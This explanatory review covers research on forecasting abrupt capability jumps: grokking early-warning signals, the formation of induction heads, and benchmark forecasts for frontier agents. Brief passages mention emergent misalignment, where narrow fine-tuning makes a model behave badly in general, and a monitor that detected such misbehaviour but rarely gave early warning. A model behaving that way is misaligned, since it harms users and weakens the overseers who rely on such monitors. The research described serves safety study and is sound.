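The eigenvalues λ of this table of covariances show how much of the variation belongs to each independent pattern of change. Their main indicator, the spectral heat capacity, is the variance of the eigenvalues. A second measure, the participation ratio, estimates how many patterns are active:

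participation ratio = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

If the losses on two examples each have a variance of 1 and fluctuate independently, both eigenvalues are 1, the heat capacity is 0 and the participation ratio is 2. If their correlation rises to 0.9, the eigenvalues become 1.9 and 0.1. The heat capacity rises to 0.81 and the participation ratio falls to about 1.1, because almost all the variation now follows one shared pattern.

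Hennick and Corlouer argue that the indicator can precede even some sudden transitions, because a network has to turn in a new direction before it can move far along it. They tested the indicator on grokking and three other kinds of transition, including emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning makes a model behave badly in general. The measurement takes little compute, since it only requires the loss on each probe example. But the probe set must contain examples that the new skill affects, which is hard to arrange for an unforeseen ability. Howe also objects that the study gives no lead times or false-alarm rates, so it is unclear how well the indicator would work as an alarm.

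### The loss-landscape signal

Yongzhong Xu's *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* does give a lead time for each run. The signal depends on whether the order of two training steps matters. On a flat field, walking north and then east leads to the same place as walking east and then north. On a curved surface, the two routes can end in different places. Xu takes two batches, A and B, tries the corresponding steps in both orders from the same parameters, and calculates

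defect = distance between the two end points / (length of step A · length of step B)

An alarm goes off when the median of five such measurements exceeds both 20 and ten times its value at the start of training.

One task was SCAN, in which a network turns commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Of 13 runs, 12 grokked. The alarm went off before the jump in 11 of these, with a median lead of 6,200 steps, and did not go off in the other. In the second task, the network tracked how deeply brackets were nested. The alarm went off before the jump in all 15 runs that grokked, with a median lead of 6,400 steps.

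Xu fitted a law to the 11 SCAN runs:

lead = 0.149 × (grokking time)^1.18

The fit looks excellent, with an R² of 0.990. The table compares the law with five of the runs.

| Grokking step | Alarm step | Actual lead | Lead according to the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 | 800 | 900 | about 970 |
| 4,000 | 1,500 | 2,500 | about 2,650 |
| 16,000 | 1,500 | 14,500 | about 13,600 |
| 27,000 | 2,000 | 25,000 | about 25,200 |
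| 115,000 | 3,000 | 112,000 | about 139,600 |

The law cannot hold for the slowest run, because it puts the alarm about 24,600 steps before training began. It fails in the same way for every run that groks after more than about 39,000 steps, because the lead it predicts is longer than the time from the start of training to the jump.

The law is also of little use for shorter runs. A forecaster knows only when the alarm went off and has to work backwards from that to the grokking time. According to the law, an alarm at step 1,500 could mean grokking at about step 4,700 or about step 29,300. An alarm after about step 2,400 matches no grokking time, although the alarm in the slowest run came at step 3,000. In the actual results, two runs with the same learning rate both had an alarm at step 1,500, but one grokked at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000.

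The fit is close mostly because the lead is defined as the grokking time minus the alarm time. Alarms came between steps 700 and 3,000, usually long before grokking, so the lead is usually close to the grokking time itself. An alarm at step 1,000 of every run would also produce an exponent above 1.

*First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) calibrates a law for the delay on 10 runs and tests it on 46 others, with different learning rates, weight decay and tasks. One version of the law needs a quantity that nobody can observe until grokking is complete, so the paper uses it only as a baseline.

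The bracket runs show how much a stricter definition of grokking can lengthen the lead. In three of them, the alarm went off at step 200. The leads are 400, 800 and 1,200 steps if grokking means reaching 95% accuracy, but 2,700, 7,300 and 4,200 steps if it means holding 98% for three consecutive tests.

Xu reports "no false positives" in six control runs without weight decay, but this means that none of the controls grokked, which doesn't show that the alarm never triggered. In the earlier modular-arithmetic experiments, the defect grew 30- to 50-fold in networks that did not grok, well above the tenfold threshold that is part of the alarm rule. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), which describes those experiments, acknowledges that the size of the defect distinguishes the networks that grokked from the others only in retrospect.

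Xu also tried to change when networks grok. Noise that increased the defect made SCAN networks grok about 32% sooner than the fastest ordinary run, and suppressing the associated part of the gradient delayed or prevented grokking on all three tasks. The process behind the signal therefore seems to matter for grokking. The signal can still be an unreliable warning if that process starts in some networks but never finishes.

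### A detector with measured false alarms

Wang and colleagues tested a signal computed from the network's outputs. Every two steps, they recorded the probability the network gave to the correct answer on each of 100 training problems. They summarised these probabilities with 19 points of their distribution and fitted a linear rule for how the points changed within a 500-step window. The signal is the share of the change in these points that the rule does not reproduce, so it is large when the outputs change irregularly.

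Their main rule raises an alarm when this error exceeds ten times the run's own baseline in two consecutive windows. It caught 80% of the jumps, with false alarms in 50% of the negative runs and a median lead of 1,068 steps. An alarm that went off at random in half of all runs would have the same false-alarm rate but catch only 50% of the jumps, so the signal seems to contain some information. However, five jumps are too few to tell how much.

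A score based on the same signal ranked a run that grokked above one that didn't about 93% of the time. A score that ranks runs this well can still make a poor alarm, because a forecaster has to choose a cut-off before seeing the other runs, and the chosen cut-off did not carry over to another set of seeds.

Some of the networks counted as false alarms might have generalised with more training. Training stopped at step 6,000, but without weight decay some networks in this setting generalise only after step 500,000.

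Wang and colleagues also compared their signal with the weight norm, which helps to show which runs will grok but not when. On a shared set of 22 runs, the norm ranked grokking runs above the others 98% of the time. The largest value of their signal did so only 41% of the time, which is worse than chance. The researchers tested both measures as alarms on new seeds, using cut-offs set on earlier ones. The norm raised no alarms, while their signal caught 75% of the jumps with a median lead of 274 steps.

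The evidence for other signals also comes mostly from runs that grokked. Truong (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, tracks how evenly a network's internal representations spread over the available directions. Across 10 seeds and three arithmetic tasks, this measure fell below a threshold before grokking in every run, on average 1,020 steps ahead. The 95% confidence interval for how often the drop precedes grokking is 69% to 100%. This interval covers only networks that grok, so it doesn't show how often the signal gives false alarms. Truong doesn't claim that the threshold applies to other network designs.

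*Less is More* (2025) reports that the local dimension of the representations of training examples starts to drop in runs that grok. Notsawo and colleagues use only the training curve. They apply a Fourier transform, which separates the curve into slow and fast oscillations, and treat strong slow oscillations early in training as a sign that the network will grok. This could help researchers stop runs that are unlikely to grok, but it doesn't predict when grokking will happen.

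### One success among 63 detector settings

Mehendale and Chopra show how easily a detector can seem to work. A network that has learned modular addition has wave patterns in its weights, so they measured how closely each unit's weights followed a single wave. They also tracked several other quantities, including the gradient norm, which measures how steeply the loss changes as the weights change. They counted an alarm when a quantity rose more than three standard deviations above its average during a baseline period at the start of the run.

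The negative runs were five of the simpler network, trained on random answers, and seven of the transformer, which memorised the real answers but never generalised.

| Network and signal | Baseline period (steps) | Jumps with an earlier alarm | False alarms | Median lead (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network, wave pattern | 2,500 | 15 of 15 | 5 of 5 | 10,000 |
| Simple network, wave pattern | 5,000 | 15 of 15 | 5 of 5 | 7,500 |
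| Simple network, wave pattern | 10,000 | 15 of 15 | 5 of 5 | 2,500 |
| Simple network, gradient norm | 2,500 | 15 of 15 | 5 of 5 | 9,000 |
| Simple network, gradient norm | 5,000 | 15 of 15 | 0 of 5 | 2,500 |
| Simple network, gradient norm | 10,000 | 3 of 15 | 3 of 5 | 0 |
| Transformer, wave pattern | 5,000 | 14 of 14 | 7 of 7 | 5,250 |

In the simple network, the wave pattern rose steadily from the start, so the alarm went off almost as soon as the baseline period ended. A shorter baseline therefore gave a longer lead without adding any information. The 10,000-step lead in the first row is worthless because the same alarm went off in every negative run.

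Mehendale and Chopra tried 63 combinations of signal, baseline and threshold. Only one, which used the gradient norm with a 5,000-step baseline, gave an early alarm in every seed without a false alarm. Halving the baseline caused false alarms in all five negative runs, and doubling it caused the alarm to miss most of the jumps. They call the result exploratory because they tried so many combinations.

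Even the perfect hit rate is weak evidence here, because the 15 simple networks grokked at nearly the same time, at step 12,633 on average with a standard deviation of about 300. A warning issued automatically at step 10,000 would also have been early in every seed. Only the absence of warnings in the five networks trained on random answers is informative, and these networks are easy to tell apart from the others because they never completely fitted even their own training data.

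The seven transformers are a fairer test because they learned the real training answers perfectly, as the successful ones did. The wave pattern triggered an alarm in all seven. Like the RankMe collapse in Billa's experiments, the pattern seems to reflect general progress in training, whether or not a jump is coming.

### The 466-run benchmark

Howe collected 466 training runs to test alarms on a larger scale. Some networks learned modular arithmetic, and others learned to classify handwritten digits. Some runs included changes to the usual course of training, such as holding the weight norm fixed, that moved the jump by a factor of up to about 100. This makes the collection a much harder test than runs that differ only in their seeds.

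A forecaster that combined several signals worked well under familiar conditions. On new seeds of the digit task, it gave a median lead of 10,400 steps, or 60% of the delay before grokking. It raised no false alarms in networks that had settled into a wrong solution. Howe also registered four predictions in advance for fresh runs. All four came true, and the lead was 18,000 steps.

When Howe fitted the forecasters to ordinary runs and tested them on runs where he had intervened in the training, the median lead time of an alarm based on the weight norm fell to zero. In ordinary runs, networks with certain norms never generalised, so the alarm did not go off at those values. The interventions held the norm at such values, but the networks still generalised.

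The combined forecaster failed for the same reason, since it used the norm to suppress false alarms. A simpler probe of what the network had learned still gave 4,400 to 16,400 steps of warning, but it was more prone to false alarms. The features that made the combined forecaster reliable in familiar conditions failed when conditions changed, which is a serious problem for practical use because developers often change their training methods.

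Howe could fix the alarm where he understood the mechanism. He combined the simpler probe with a range of workable norms, which he took from earlier research rather than fitting it to the benchmark. This version gave 12,400 steps of warning under altered training, or 53% of the delay, and missed no jumps. Thresholds fitted to the arithmetic task did not work on the digit task, and vice versa.

On the arithmetic runs, no forecaster could keep false alarms at 5% or below. Some negative runs had formed all the internal structure needed for the task, but something else prevented them from generalising. On the progress measures Howe used, these runs looked closer to a jump than the runs that were about to make one.

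The longest lead in the benchmark, 34,200 steps, came from a label-free signal, one that doesn't require the correct answers. The signal passed an initial validation but failed a confirmation test that Howe had registered in advance, raising false alarms in new negative runs. Closer analysis showed that within individual runs it mostly detected the intervention, not the approaching jump. Hennick and Corlouer's indicator belongs to the same broad family, so it needs a similar test before anyone relies on it.

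### Why these leads don't carry over to language models

Some of these leads are enormous in epochs. Mehendale and Chopra used full batches, so the 2,500-step lead of their best detector is also 2,500 epochs. The 1,068-step lead of Wang and colleagues is about 145 epochs if each batch holds 512 problems and about 530 if it holds half the training set. (Their description of the batch size supports either reading.)

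Grokking and single-pass pretraining differ in more than units. A grokking network spends most of its training on problems it can already answer, and the detector gives its warning during that long plateau. Each further pass is another chance for training to replace the memorised answers with a rule. In single-pass training, almost every batch is new, so the model has no fixed set of examples to memorise and then revisit thousands of times. Without such a plateau, there is no obvious equivalent to a detector that gives its warning 60% of the way back from the plateau's end.

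Near-perfect predictions also mean something different in language models. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* points out that a language model's loss may already be low on text it has not yet seen. The model can't have memorised that text through repetition, so it must be combining patterns from earlier text, which many grokking studies would count as generalisation. Studying grokking in language models therefore required a different definition, and the paper compares the training loss with performance on separate benchmarks.

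By contrast, *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) finds that grokking is typically limited to small algorithmic datasets, that it usually weakens as the dataset grows, and that attempts to observe its standard form in realistic settings have failed. The two papers' findings are more compatible than they seem, because the delayed improvements reported for language models are not the standard form. If grokking weakens with more data, the delay shortens, leaving less time for a warning.

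## Forecasting when induction heads form

Early in training, language models abruptly learn to continue a sequence that has already appeared in the same text, and this improvement doesn't depend on repeated passes through the data. Researchers understand the mechanism behind this ability, called an induction head. One part of the mechanism often forms before the ability does, so it can serve as a leading indicator. Researchers have tested this indicator more strictly than most of the signals used to predict grokking.

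### How an induction head works

If token B followed token A earlier in a text, an induction head makes B more probable when A appears again. For example, if a novel has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the model reads "Mrs" again, the head makes "Dursley" more probable as the next word. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) identifies these heads by showing models random sequences of tokens twice. A model can't have memorised such a sequence, so it can predict the second copy only by looking back at the first.

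An attention head is a component that moves information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. An induction head depends on another head in an earlier layer:

1. The *previous-token head* copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of "Dursley" then also records that "Mrs" came just before.
2. The *induction head* starts from the second "Mrs", looks for a position that records "Mrs" as the token before it, finds "Dursley" and raises its probability.

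Without the previous-token head, nothing at the position of "Dursley" shows that "Mrs" came before it, so the induction head has nothing to match. Ordinary one-layer models never form induction heads, because the induction head has to use the previous-token head's output, which requires a second layer. Olsson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the architecture so that a head could search by the previous token directly. One-layer models then learned to use repetition, and deeper models learned to do so earlier than usual.

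In ordinary models with two or more layers, the jump came between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, or 1% to 2% of the way through training for the large ones. The researchers measured the jump by comparing the loss at the 500th token of a text with the loss at the 50th. The extra context lowered the loss by less than 0.15 nats before the jump and by about 0.4 nats after it, in models of very different sizes. The models also became worse at some predictions, such as the first "Mrs Potter" in a passage that had already mentioned "Mrs Dursley" twice.

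An induction circuit needs a previous-token head, but that head may not form early enough to give useful warning. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) gave a small model perfect attention to the previous token from the start of training. Its loss still stayed flat and then dropped abruptly, because the model also had to learn to match tokens and copy the answer to its output. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) prove that attention to the previous token develops last in a simplified model. The second layer can start learning first because the untrained first layer averages over earlier tokens, which provides a weak signal. Monitoring previous-token attention in that model would therefore detect the circuit only as it was completed. Experiments are needed to determine whether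 previous-token attention gives any warning in a normal transformer.

### Predicting the jump from the training settings

Some forecasts don't need to look inside the model. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2026), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models of 50 to 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text, with different batch sizes and context lengths. They added six Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and fitted a formula to 35 models in total:

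U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

Doubling the batch size (the number of sequences in a batch) cuts the number of training steps before induction heads start to form by about 23%, and doubling the context length (the number of tokens in each sequence) cuts it by about 35%. The number of parameters made no significant difference. Developers choose the batch size and context length in advance, so they can make this forecast before training starts.

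The predicted and observed numbers of tokens at the jump have a correlation of 0.986, but this overstates the formula's accuracy because both numbers include the tokens per step, B · C, which ranged from about 500 to 2 million across the models. Predicting the step itself is harder. When Aoyama and colleagues repeatedly fitted the formula to four fifths of the models and tested it on the rest, R² ranged from 0.77 to 0.93.

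They also trained models with three seeds at each of six settings. The table compares the average results with the formula's predictions, calculated with its unrounded constants.

| Sequences per batch | Tokens per sequence | Predicted step | Observed step | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 16,000 | 20,300 | −21% |
| 16 | 256 | 6,800 | 6,700 | +1% |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,900 | 3,200 | −10% |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,900 | 2,900 | −34% |
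| 128 | 1,024 | 1,350 | 970 | +39% |
| 512 | 1,024 | 810 | 810 | under 1% |

The standard deviation between seeds was only about 2% to 16%, too small to explain the largest errors. These settings were among those used to fit the formula, so errors on new settings could be larger.

The study also examined word-pair statistics, which helped to predict whether induction heads form but not when. One statistic is how often a token reappears in the same context. The other is how often the token after it is also the same as before. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 models on text with different combinations of the two and estimated the boundary between success and failure:

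reliability = 0.156 · frequency^(−0.378)

If 10% of tokens are repeats, induction heads form only when the token that followed the first occurrence also follows the repeat at least about 37% of the time. If 50% are repeats, about 20% is enough. In ordinary web text, changing the share of passages with repeated pairs had no significant effect on when the heads started to form, but it affected how quickly they strengthened.

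The effect of context length on formation time depends on the task. Muşat and colleagues prove that formation time in their simplified model grows with the square of the number of items in the context, because the model has more items to search through. In natural text, a longer context also means more tokens per step and more repeated pairs, and these benefits seem to outweigh the harder search. A formula fitted to one kind of data may therefore predict even the direction of the effect incorrectly for another.

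### Thirty runs with different seeds

A formula based on training settings gives the same prediction for every seed. The precursor can do better, as Howe showed by comparing two alarms in 30 small language models. The models were two-layer transformers trained on an artificial language with repeated sequences. The distance between repetitions varied, so the models couldn't succeed by always copying from a fixed number of positions back.

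The jump is the point where a model's advantage on repeated sequences reaches 2 nats in two successive measurements. An advantage of that size makes the correct token about seven times as probable. The alarm goes off when the first layer's score for attention to the previous token reaches 0.10.

The jumps came between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm went off 825 to 1,125 steps before each one, with a median lead of 975 steps, or about 15% of the time to the jump. An alarm based on training loss had the same rank correlation with the time of the jump, 0.977, but led by only 50 steps, even though Howe had chosen the best loss threshold in hindsight. Small early improvements in copying did not help predict when the jump would come (rank correlation −0.03).

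Someone who knew only the usual range could predict a jump at step 6,525 in every run and never be wrong by more than 875 steps. Predicting the jump 975 steps after the precursor triggers the alarm cuts the largest error to 150 steps. This forecast is about six times as precise, but it can be made only after about 85% of the time to the jump has passed.

### Runs in which the ability could not form

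To measure false alarms, Howe trained 15 models for which induction was either useless or impossible. Ten were trained on the same language without any repetition, so learning to copy would not have helped them. The other five had only one layer, which made induction impossible. The alarm did not go off for any of the 15.

This was partly because the test was easy. Howe had expected previous-token heads to form even without repetition and cause false alarms. But the models could predict this language from the current token alone, and in the ten runs without repetition the previous-token score never exceeded 0.061.

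A harder test used a language in which the next token also depends on the one before the current token, so previous-token heads are useful even if the model never learns to copy. In ten runs where induction heads could not form, the simple alarm went off every time, between steps 650 and 4,400. It had detected a real previous-token head, but the model was using that head for something other than induction.

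The corrected rule required two signals in the same measurement: the previous-token score and a small early advantage on repeated sequences. Neither was reliable alone in this language, since the second also went off too early in 2 of 10 runs. The combined rule raised no false alarms in the ten negative runs. In ten runs where the ability formed, the rule's alarms came in the same order as the jumps, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. Howe had chosen the combined rule before these runs. Two earlier attempts to design such a language had failed.

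The combination's success is a little surprising, because early copying did not help predict timing in the first language. In the second, previous-token heads form early for unrelated reasons, so the copying signal probably determines when the combined alarm goes off. It is hard to predict which signal would matter in a third language. The combined alarm also relies partly on behaviour, so it can't warn of an ability that shows no early trace in a model's outputs.

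Across all 33 negative runs, the combined alarm had no false alarms. This still allows a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9%, because at a rate of 8.7% there would be a 5% chance of seeing none:

(1 − 0.087)^33 ≈ 0.05

That bound holds only if the 33 runs are a random sample of the cases a forecaster would meet, but most of them were easy. The simple alarm is known to have failed only on the ten runs in the harder language. Zero false alarms in those ten runs is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 26%.

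### Prediction intervals and blind tests

Howe turned the simple alarm into a range of dates with a method called split conformal prediction. It uses one group of runs to learn how wrong the forecasts tend to be, then applies that margin to new runs:

1. For each of 15 calibration runs, predict a jump 975 steps after the alarm.
2. Measure how far each prediction is from the actual jump.
3. Choose a margin that should cover at least 90% of new runs. With 15 runs, the standard procedure takes the largest of the 15 errors.
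4. For a new run, add and subtract this margin from the predicted step.

The margin was 150 steps, so the interval was 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. It contained the jump in all 15 remaining runs. The same method works with the loss threshold in place of the precursor, but it produces the interval only about 50 steps before the jump.

The coverage guarantee applies only if new runs come from the same conditions as the calibration runs. To test the rule under different conditions, Howe froze it, recorded it publicly, and then trained new models and scored each set once. The interval contained the jump in 10 of 10 runs in one blind test, which used wider models and less frequent repetition, and in 9 of 10 runs in another, which used a new language.

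A further experiment showed that a fixed delay doesn't work in general. Halving the learning rate made the gap between alarm and jump 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. A typical gap of 975 steps would grow to more than 2,200, far outside the interval. The two blind tests had succeeded because their changes happened to have little effect on the pace of learning.

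The ratio between the two times was more stable. Across 80 runs, the alarm came at 74% to 90% of the time to the jump, with a median of 84.3%. The jump therefore came at about 1.19 times the alarm step, with a range of 1.11 to 1.36. Howe noticed this only after the experiments, so he tested the new rule, without further changes, on runs with a new learning rate. All five jumps fell within the predicted range.

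| Test | What was new | Predicted range | Jumps in range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out runs | Seed | 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm | 15 of 15 |
| Blind test 1 | Wider model, less repetition | 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm | 10 of 10 |
| Blind test 2 | Language | 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm | 9 of 10 |
| Blind test 3 | Learning rate | 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step | 5 of 5 |

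The blind tests together covered 24 of 25 jumps, which is compatible with a true coverage from about 80% to nearly 100%. The ratio rule alone succeeded five times out of five, which is compatible with a true coverage as low as 48%. The public record makes it hard to adjust the rules afterwards, but the record is in Howe's own repository and no outside group ran the tests.

As an example of the final rule, suppose the alarm goes off at step 5,500:

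earliest jump = 1.11 · 5,500 = 6,105

latest jump = 1.36 · 5,500 = 7,480

The best single guess is about step 6,545. The range is 1,375 steps wide, compared with 300 for the fixed rule, because it has to cover many different settings. It would be of little use in the original setup, where all 30 jumps fell within 1,750 steps of one another. It is more useful when a developer changes the settings and no longer knows when to expect the jump.

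The ratio also limits how many epochs of warning the alarm can give. At the median, the lead is about 16% of the time to the jump, so a lead of more than one epoch would require a jump after more than six epochs. A language model trained for one epoch would get a lead of at most about a sixth of an epoch, even if the jump came at the end of training.

### Public Pythia and OLMo checkpoints

Howe then looked for the same order of events in public models, starting with five training runs of Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters. At step 512, after 1.07 billion tokens, the previous-token score had reached 0.37, while the advantage on repeated sequences was only 0.022 nats. By the next checkpoint, at step 1,000, that advantage was 9.7 nats. The precursor clearly came first, but the advantage followed within a few hundred steps of step 512, or about 0.003 of an epoch. This is still a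 clearer result than Billa got on Pythia with a more general measure.

The precursor also came before the ability in two generations of OLMo models. In the first, the precursor was present at 8 billion training tokens, and the ability passed the 2-nat threshold by 12 billion. In the second, the precursor was present at 1 billion tokens, with no sign of the ability. The ability had appeared by the next checkpoint examined, at 21 billion.

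The public checkpoints also show that the formula based on training settings makes errors. For Pythia, it predicts that the jump starts at about step 400, but induction heads had still not formed at step 512. For batches of about 4 million tokens, which the first OLMo models used, it predicts a jump after roughly 1.1 to 1.3 billion tokens. In the model that Howe examined, the ability was still below the threshold at 8 billion tokens. The two studies define the jump differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. A more likely cause is the learning rate, which the formula leaves out.

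None of this tests forecasts for individual seeds. All five Pythia runs jumped between the same two checkpoints, so there were no differences in timing to predict. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, released nine additional seeds at each of five Pythia sizes, so Howe isn't quite right that public collections contain only one run per configuration. But checkpoint spacing is still an obstacle, because these runs also have none between steps 512 and 1,000. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten public GPT-2 runs with 600 checkpoints each, which might allow a better test.

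Forecasts could also target abilities that appear later in training. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* examines repetition tasks that different Pythia seeds learn at different times. The researchers took attention patterns from the first checkpoint that solved a task and put them into the checkpoint before it. Replacing the patterns of 16 heads recovered most of the missing performance, so attention had limited the earlier checkpoint. In the paper's main example, however, a previous-token pattern and a copying pattern both appeared between the same two checkpoints, 1,000 steps apart. Forecasting these tasks would need either a longer lead or more frequent checkpoints.

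Pythia also shows that an ability can fade after it appears. In the 70-million-parameter model, the induction score fell from 0.93 to 0.36 by the time the model had trained on 67 billion tokens. Anyone who stopped measuring after a successful forecast would miss the decline.

### Obstacles to forecasting abilities in large models

The largest obstacle is that researchers don't know the precursors of most abilities. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes two other promising cases, in which attention to grammatical structure forms before performance on a grammar test improves, and components that recall facts form before a model's factual knowledge improves. But researchers usually find such precursors by studying the finished mechanism in a model that already has the ability, then looking back through the model's checkpoints. They can't do this for an ability that no model has yet shown.

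Without an early precursor, a monitor can give little warning of more worrying behaviours. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) uses a model's internal state to estimate how often the model will behave badly after narrow fine-tuning. The paper reports that the estimate crossed the danger level of 6% at the same time as the behaviour in 16 of 24 runs, earlier in 4 and later in 4, so the median lead was zero. The monitor was good at recognising the problem, with a false-alarm rate of only 2%, but it usually gave no advance warning.

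Calibration is also difficult because a developer trains a frontier model only once. Howe used 118 small language-model runs, all on a single consumer graphics card, to find the typical gap between alarm and jump and how much it varies. A single large run can't establish either. The alarm comes at about 84% of the time to the jump, but nobody knows why. A developer could measure this ratio on small models and apply it to the large one, but nobody has shown that it stays the same across model sizes or for other abilities.

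Large models also lack negative runs. Howe proposes making them by removing the training data that teaches an ability, which is possible at any scale but expensive. Some suitable models may already exist. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the Deep Ignorance project, which trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text without information about biological hazards. These models didn't acquire the targeted knowledge, so researchers could use them to test whether an alarm for it stays silent. Researchers would also need harder cases, like Howe's second language, in which the precursor forms for a different reason. Such cases may be common in large models trained on varied text, because many of their internal components probably serve several purposes.

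## Forecasts and surprises in frontier models

Outsiders can't follow a frontier model's training and often don't know its size or what text it learned from, so they forecast its scores from the release dates and scores of earlier models. Such forecasts, made a year ahead, have come close on some benchmarks and fallen far short on others.

### Forecasts from release dates

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six ways of predicting the best score on a benchmark at a given time. Two of them fit an S-shaped curve that runs straight from training compute or release date to the score. The other four go through a measure of general capability:

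capability = c · x + d

score = σ(e · capability + f)

Here x is the release date or the logarithm of training compute, σ is the S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and the other letters are fitted constants. The researchers fit the first formula only to frontier models and the second to all models. A frontier model is one that no earlier model had beaten (or, when x is based on compute, no model trained with less compute).

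The researchers tried two measures of capability: the first principal component of a model's benchmark scores, as in observational scaling laws, and its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. Under the standard Elo formula, a 100-point lead means people prefer the higher-rated model about 64% of the time. With either measure, a forecaster can start from a future release date alone, unlike with observational scaling laws.

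Pimpale and colleagues tested the methods on 38 existing models and six question-answering benchmarks. They sorted the models by date into four groups and predicted each group after the first by fitting each method to all the earlier groups. The table gives the root-mean-square error for frontier models, in percentage points.

| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
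|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

A model's release date probably captures both the growth in compute and the improvement in training methods, though it doesn't describe how the model works. For their real forecasts, the researchers chose the second-best route, from release date through Elo, because almost every frontier model has an Elo rating and many lack the other benchmark scores.

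These errors are a poor guide to forecasts a year ahead. Each group contained only a few frontier models, and some of the test windows were just two months long. None of the six benchmarks involved agents, although the researchers wanted to forecast agents.

### The agent forecasts against the results

The real forecasts were for January 2026 and covered three benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified tests software engineering, Cybench consists of tasks from professional hacking competitions, and RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning problems. On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the performance of the code a model starts with, and 1 matches that of human experts.

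An agent's score depends heavily on its scaffold, the program that gives the model its tools and instructions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the researchers' simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one. The researchers therefore made a low forecast from their own tests and a high one that also used the best published results. For RE-Bench, they had the evaluation group METR's scores for only eight models and made one forecast.

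At about the same time, 421 people answered a forecasting survey by the AI Digest. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with the best scores at the end of 2025. The table also includes the high forecasts by Pimpale and colleagues and their single forecast for RE-Bench.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Forecast from release dates | Survey median | Best score, end of 2025 |
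|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | none | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | none | 40% | 40.7% |

The formula and the survey were both slightly too high on the software benchmark and far too low on the hacking one. On RE-Bench, the survey was almost exactly right, while the formula predicted less than a quarter of the actual gain. Part of that gap comes from the test itself, because METR had put little effort into getting the best performance from the models used for the forecast, and the final score comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks.

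Pimpale and colleagues also predicted when agents would reach specific benchmark scores. Their central estimate for expert-level performance on RE-Bench was December 2026, about a year too late. The 95% interval, from August 2025 to May 2033, contained the real date, but an interval of nearly eight years is little help in preparing. For a score of 90% on SWE-bench Verified, their central estimate was March 2026, with an interval from October 2025 to September 2027.

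They had warned that their forecasts might be too low. Most of their data came from models that had improved through more pretraining. OpenAI's o1 had just introduced models that reason at length before they answer, and the fitted curves did not account for that change.

The survey's near-perfect result on FrontierMath is less impressive than it looks because OpenAI's o3 raised the best score from 2% to 24% around the time the survey opened. Anyone who knew of o3 had only the rest of the rise to predict. Epoch AI suggests that the Cybench forecasts were low because some people didn't extend the existing trend and others expected laboratories to withhold high scores that might bring scrutiny. The second group was trying to predict what companies would publish as well as what models could do.

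The respondents were also unusual, so their accuracy on benchmarks may not carry over to other forecasters. Most worked in AI and had done so for five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

### Todd's scoring of 18 months of forecasts

Forecasts that reached into 2026 did much worse. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored predictions by several groups, including his own. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts were closer but still underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

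In August 2025, Todd joined a forecasting panel and predicted that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He was more optimistic than most of the panel. The score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026, so his forecast was 62 points too low with three months left. He also underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. He forecast 23% for the end of 2026, but models had already scored 53% at the end of 2025.

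Todd did better on METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. Most of the panel expected three hours by the end of 2026, and models got there in April. Todd had predicted six hours, which still looked about right in October. Three of his five formal forecasts fell within his intervals, and in the other two he predicted slower progress than occurred. But all five depend on the general pace of AI, so one wrong assumption can spoil several at once, and they amount to fewer than five independent tests.

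Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether the faster trend would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

FrontierMath shows how much both points matter. On an S-shaped curve, steady progress multiplies the odds of success by the same factor each year. A forecaster at the end of 2025 could have measured that factor from the 2% before o3 or from the 24% after it:

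- From 24% to 40.7% in a year, the odds roughly double. Nine months later, the score would be about 55%.
- From 2% to 40.7% in a year, the odds rise about 34-fold. Nine months later, the score would be about 91%.

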